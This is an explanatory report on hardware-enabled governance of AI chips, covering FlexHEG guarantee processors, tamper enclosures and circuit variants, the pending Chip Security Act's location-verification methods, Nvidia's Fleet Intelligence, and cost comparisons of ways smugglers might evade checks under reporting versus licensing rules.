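*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a workshop report by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, warns that false alarms also become expensive at scale. If each enclosure raised one false alarm in a hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, that would cost $3 million a year, plus the cost of interrupted computing.

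#### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card because data passing between servers has to go through the card. A small separate chip with a published design is easier for outsiders to audit than an entire accelerator. It could also stop working unless the owner installs an update every few months, so repairs would reach machines whose owners would otherwise decline them, as cryptocurrency miners declined Nvidia's drivers. An attacker might have to find a new attack after each repair, unless the first one also let them disable the update requirement.

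Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues suggest using three, from different manufacturers, which vote on each decision, so an attacker would have to break two different designs. A separate processor also has to be cryptographically paired with its accelerator. Otherwise a smuggler could obtain accelerators before anyone fitted the processors, and would not need to break any security.

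#### Adding up the layers

Suppose it costs $40 million to find a way through the enclosure, $20 million to find a flaw in the guarantee processor and $30 million to find a way past the security blocks. If the three breaks are independent, the identification cost is $90 million, or $9,000 per chip for a fleet of 10,000. If the same company designed all three parts, one theft of its files could make all three breaks cheaper.

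The costs also add up only if the attacker has to get through every layer. An attacker who took control of the guarantee processor through a flaw reachable over the network would not have to open the enclosure. The security blocks would still require licences from outside, provided they did not rely on the guarantee processor to approve those licences.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. The separation also prevents a flaw in the processor from switching off the sensors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest connecting protections so that they check and trigger one another. An attacker could not then study each part in isolation, so identifying a working attack could take more effort than identifying one for each part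 separately. The connections would need careful design, because an attacker could cut a shared alarm line.

Ansari thinks that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable states. That is too strong if a chip needs only a few edits. At 20 hours per chip, 50 stations could finish 10,000 accelerators in ten months. If each chip needed 1,000 edits of an hour each, the same stations would take more than 40 years. Ansari considers backdoors inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, and none of the layers makes it more expensive to use the same backdoor on another chip. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

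### Varying and disguising the circuits

O'Gara and colleagues suggest building key parts from reconfigurable logic, circuits whose function depends on settings loaded after manufacture. The maker could then give each batch a different arrangement without paying for new production masks, so an attack designed for one arrangement would work on only a fraction of the fleet.

Suppose the first break costs $50 million and adapting it to each further variant costs $2 million. With twenty variants, the 19 adaptations would add $38 million, or $3,800 per chip across a fleet of 10,000. If every chip had its own variant, the cost of exploiting each one would include the $2 million adaptation, and unlocking the fleet would cost about $20 billion. An attacker who automated the adaptation could greatly reduce that cost.

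Variants protect best against attacks that depend on the position of a circuit, such as ion-beam edits. They can also hinder a backdoor inserted at the factory, because whoever inserts it cannot predict where the security logic will be. They do not help against a logic flaw that all the arrangements share. The circuit that loads the settings is the same on every chip. An attacker who could make it accept settings without the security checks would not need to study the variants.

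Circuit obfuscation disguises what a circuit does. Designers can use gates that look alike under a microscope but behave differently, or scatter the security logic among ordinary circuits. This slows reverse engineering, but every chip of the same design is obfuscated in the same way, so an attacker has to work it out only once. If that costs $30 million, it adds $3,000 per chip to the cost of unlocking 10,000 chips. Someone who steals the design files avoids that cost. Obfuscation would be much more effective in combination with variants, if the attacker had to reverse-engineer each one separately. Twenty variants at $30 million each would cost $600 million, or $60,000 per chip for 10,000 chips.

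Obfuscation also conflicts with the purpose of FlexHEG. Rival governments are supposed to trust the guarantee processor because they can inspect its design and compare it with finished chips. Disguising the circuit makes it harder for those governments to inspect, as well as for attackers.

The protections make different demands on the chip maker:

| Protection | Cost it mainly raises | Area | Cooling | Testing |
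|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Exploitation | 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | Little effect | Every block, since a faulty one can stop a good chip |
| Enclosure | Exploitation | Room in the server for walls, sensors and a battery | Heat has to cross the wall | False alarms over years of use |
| Guarantee processor | Identification | A separate chip or a new network card | Little effect | The design and every update |
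| Reconfigurable logic | Identification, again for each variant | Much more than fixed circuits | Some extra heat | Every variant |
| Obfuscation | Identification | Extra gates and wiring | Little effect | Faults are harder for the maker to trace |

Factory testing can create a weakness. A factory has to check a chip's billions of transistors before anyone has issued a licence for it. The convenient way is a test mode that switches off all the security blocks, but an attacker who could turn that mode back on would not need to edit any of them. The factory could avoid this by testing with real licences, but that would slow the production line.

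An essay published by IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a working prototype of the FlexHEG parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. An enclosure or network card added to existing accelerators could be ready in two to four years if it fits easily into current servers, but an attacker could separate it from the accelerator more easily than a circuit on the same piece of silicon.

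## Location checks on exported AI chips

Petrie's security blocks would take years to reach the market, but the United States is close to requiring a much simpler way to tell whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China. Although it has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

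### What the Chip Security Act requires

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Eastland reports in Bloomberg that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the final text is not public. The provisions below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in June.

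The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported data-centre AI chip, to show whether someone has diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo or another country the department names. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's approved site
- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company that has its headquarters in the United States or that Commerce considers reliable
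- a location check in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence

The bill's "attestations" are declarations made by a company, not a chip. A US company that relies on them must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair.

None of these methods disables a chip. The bill also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's guide, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the text, which says only that the act should not be read as requiring one.

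If the act passes in late December 2026, Commerce will have until about July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress and until December 2027 to require them. By December 2028 it will also have to assess possible improvements and, as part of that assessment, estimate the cost of tampering with the chips or getting around the checks "at-scale". Commerce could then take another two years to require the improvements.

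The March version required companies to tell Commerce when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Under the June version, the rule "may" include that requirement. If it doesn't, a company could run the checks and not report failures.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the March version to cost Commerce $12 million up to 2031, enough for ten more employees. In its estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), they would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. They would have little time left to find out why particular chips had stopped responding.

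### Timing a reply from the chip

The signal check relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip is at most

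**ct/2**

away, which comes to 150 kilometres for each millisecond. In optical fibre, signals travel about a third more slowly, so the true limit is usually nearer 100 kilometres.

If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark server there receives its reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The check therefore rules out China without revealing which building the chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in about a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could make that difficult. With several landmark servers, the chip must be in the area within range of all of them.

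A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, as a commentary in the Washington Examiner pointed out. Delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and a circle that suddenly reaches China looks suspicious. Relaying the question from Malaysia to a chip in China doesn't help either, because the trip to China and back adds delay. GPS is easier to fake, and its signals don't penetrate data-centre walls.

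But the timing only locates the key that signed the reply. If someone extracts the key from a chip and puts it in a computer near the landmark server, the reply will arrive on time wherever the chip is.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reported a later estimate from the institute of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used rented Google servers, which might reduce the cost. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over half a million chips, is $25 per chip.

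Location checks have gaps even without an attack. They provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and they cannot cover data centres that owners keep off the internet for security. Those sites would need inspections instead.

### What each method costs per diverted chip

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of the methods. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its authors, explained the results to Tavenner. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal checks met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS and estimates based on network connections did not meet the security criterion.

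CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks in any scenario. Feldgoise added that signal checks still have serious limitations, and CSET's *export controls* page recommends combining them with a small number of inspections.

Once the landmark servers are running, checking another chip costs almost nothing, while every inspection needs a person on site. But a smuggler who finds a flaw in the signal check could use it to get past every landmark server at once, whereas they would have to deceive each inspector separately. Even a few inspections are therefore useful beyond the chips they recover, because they can reveal that the signal check has stopped working.

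### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells its customers a way to locate their own chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which monitors how chips perform across a customer's data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

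On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will verify their identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the rule or what penalties it would impose.

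The 100,000 GPUs amount to less than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took to China, and probably few chips are in both groups. Until now, using the tool was optional, and a shell company set up to re-export chips had no reason to use it. The new requirement applies to AI cloud companies, so it may miss the distributors and resellers through whom many chips disappear. The tool may also be weaker than a timed check. If it is the same kind of software as the inventory software that CSET examined, it would be useful for honest customers but not secure against dishonest ones.

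### How a check can fail

A smuggler could defeat a location check in several ways, and the cost of repeating them differs greatly.

| Failure | One-time cost | Cost of each further chip | What the remote verifier receives | What an inspector finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip stops answering | None | None | Silence | No chip |
| A flaw common to all chips lets someone fake replies | High | Close to zero | Normal replies | No chip |
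| One extracted identity answers for many chips | Moderate | Close to zero | The same identity again and again | One chip at most |
| Someone extracts the identity of every chip | Moderate | Hours of work, some ruined chips | Normal replies | No chip |
| The chip stays put and a banned user rents it | None | Rent | Normal replies | The chip, in its place |

Not responding is by far the easiest way to evade a location check, because a chip that never answers still works as well as before. The verifier notices the silence at once but cannot tell a smuggled chip from one that is broken, in storage or offline. If 2% of 500,000 honest chips were silent at any time, a smuggled consignment of 1,000 would be hard to pick out among those 10,000. Silence from a whole consignment bought by a new company would be stronger evidence of smuggling than the same number of silent chips spread over established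 data centres.

A flaw shared by many chips is the worst case for a remote verifier because the replies look correct. Until somebody discovered the flaw, only inspectors or an informant would reveal that chips were missing. Commerce could then require new firmware and treat chips without the update as unverified. Smugglers would have to find another flaw or let their chips stop replying.

If the verifier keeps a register of chips, a single extracted identity should be nearly useless to a smuggler. With 10,000 chips on the register, a smuggler could use one key to answer for only one of them, and the other 9,999 would not reply. If replies under the same identity come from two places, the verifier knows that someone has copied it. The register should list each chip's public key as well as its serial number, so that a thief who stole the maker's certifying key could not issue new keys for chips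 already on it. Under the bill, Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and user but does not have to. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, argues that the record should be compulsory, and the 10,000-chip example supports her argument.

With a good register, smugglers would have to extract every chip's key, which is slow. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a fleet would contain many more similar chips that could be mistaken for one another. Accurate recognition also doesn't show how hard a fingerprint would be to imitate.

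Inspectors would catch any of the failures in which the chip has left the site, and they do not have to count every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing and the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 30 chips are present is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to pick about 300 for similar confidence. This works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the owner cannot prepare. Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections could leave owners time to move things before the auditors arrive, and notes that nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

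Neither method detects when a Chinese company uses a chip in an approved data centre over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. A Reuters overview in The Standard describes a separate bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

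### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Opponents also fear that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers.

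Since introducing the bill in May 2025, its sponsors have replied that the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Supporters also say that the chips already have the necessary keys, so a firmware update would be enough.

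Since Nvidia began requiring customers to use Fleet Intelligence, it has been hard to believe that locating chips is infeasible. A better objection is that the check is untested against an uncooperative owner. The H100 demonstration showed that a cooperative chip can respond to a timed challenge, but nobody appears to have published a test against an owner with a laboratory, a budget and thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check would give an early signal of suspicious activity. This is a good argument for a reporting rule, where a failed check means the United States misses a lead, but a much weaker one for a rule that relies on the check to keep chips from running.

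### Reporting compared with licensing

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, Infobae reported. He said the scandal around Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling, had increased his colleagues' support for stricter checks. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

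An attacker has very different reasons to pay for an attack under the two rules. In the earlier example, an attack costs $50 million to find and $5,000 to repeat on each chip, so using it on 10,000 chips costs $100 million in total. Under licensing, the owner of the smuggled chips, which cost $30,000 each, has $300 million of hardware that will not run without the attack, so paying is an easy decision.

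Under a reporting requirement, the same chips run anyway, so the $100 million buys only concealment. If a silent consignment exposed the shell company that bought it, and a new route cost the smugglers $20 million in fees, delays and higher prices, they would do better to let the chips go silent and set up the new route. Most smugglers under the Chip Security Act should therefore do this, and the act's success will depend on how Commerce responds to silent chips. If the government refused further sales to anyone connected with a silent consignment, new routes would cost more and forging replies would become more attractive.

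Once an attacker finds a flaw that the chips share, attacking each further chip costs almost nothing. If finding the flaw cost $50 million, then with reporting in place it would pay for itself after three such consignments. Spread over 450,000 chips, the cost would be about $111 each. Extracting the key from every one of those chips at $5,000 each would cost $2.25 billion.

The rules also differ in what the authorities can still do after somebody defeats the check. If somebody forges location reports, inspectors can still find out which chips are missing, and the United States can stop deliveries. The forgery doesn't reduce its power over the smuggled chips, because reporting never gave it any. If somebody bypasses the licence check, the chips keep running even after the authority discovers the break, and it may have no other way to stop them. Until somebody bypasses the check, licensing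 is much stronger, because the authority can refuse to renew a copied identity, whereas under reporting the owner loses nothing directly.

Licensing also puts honest owners at risk, because a licence server failure could stop every chip whose licence was about to expire. If chips only had to report their location, the same failure would result in a day of missing data.

Foster has not said where in the chip the licence check would be. If Nvidia put it in firmware, one flaw could let attackers bypass it across the fleet. Petrie's security blocks would be harder to defeat, but they need a new chip design, and the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require one. The estimate of the cost of circumvention at scale is due around December 2028, at least a year after Foster plans to introduce his bill.
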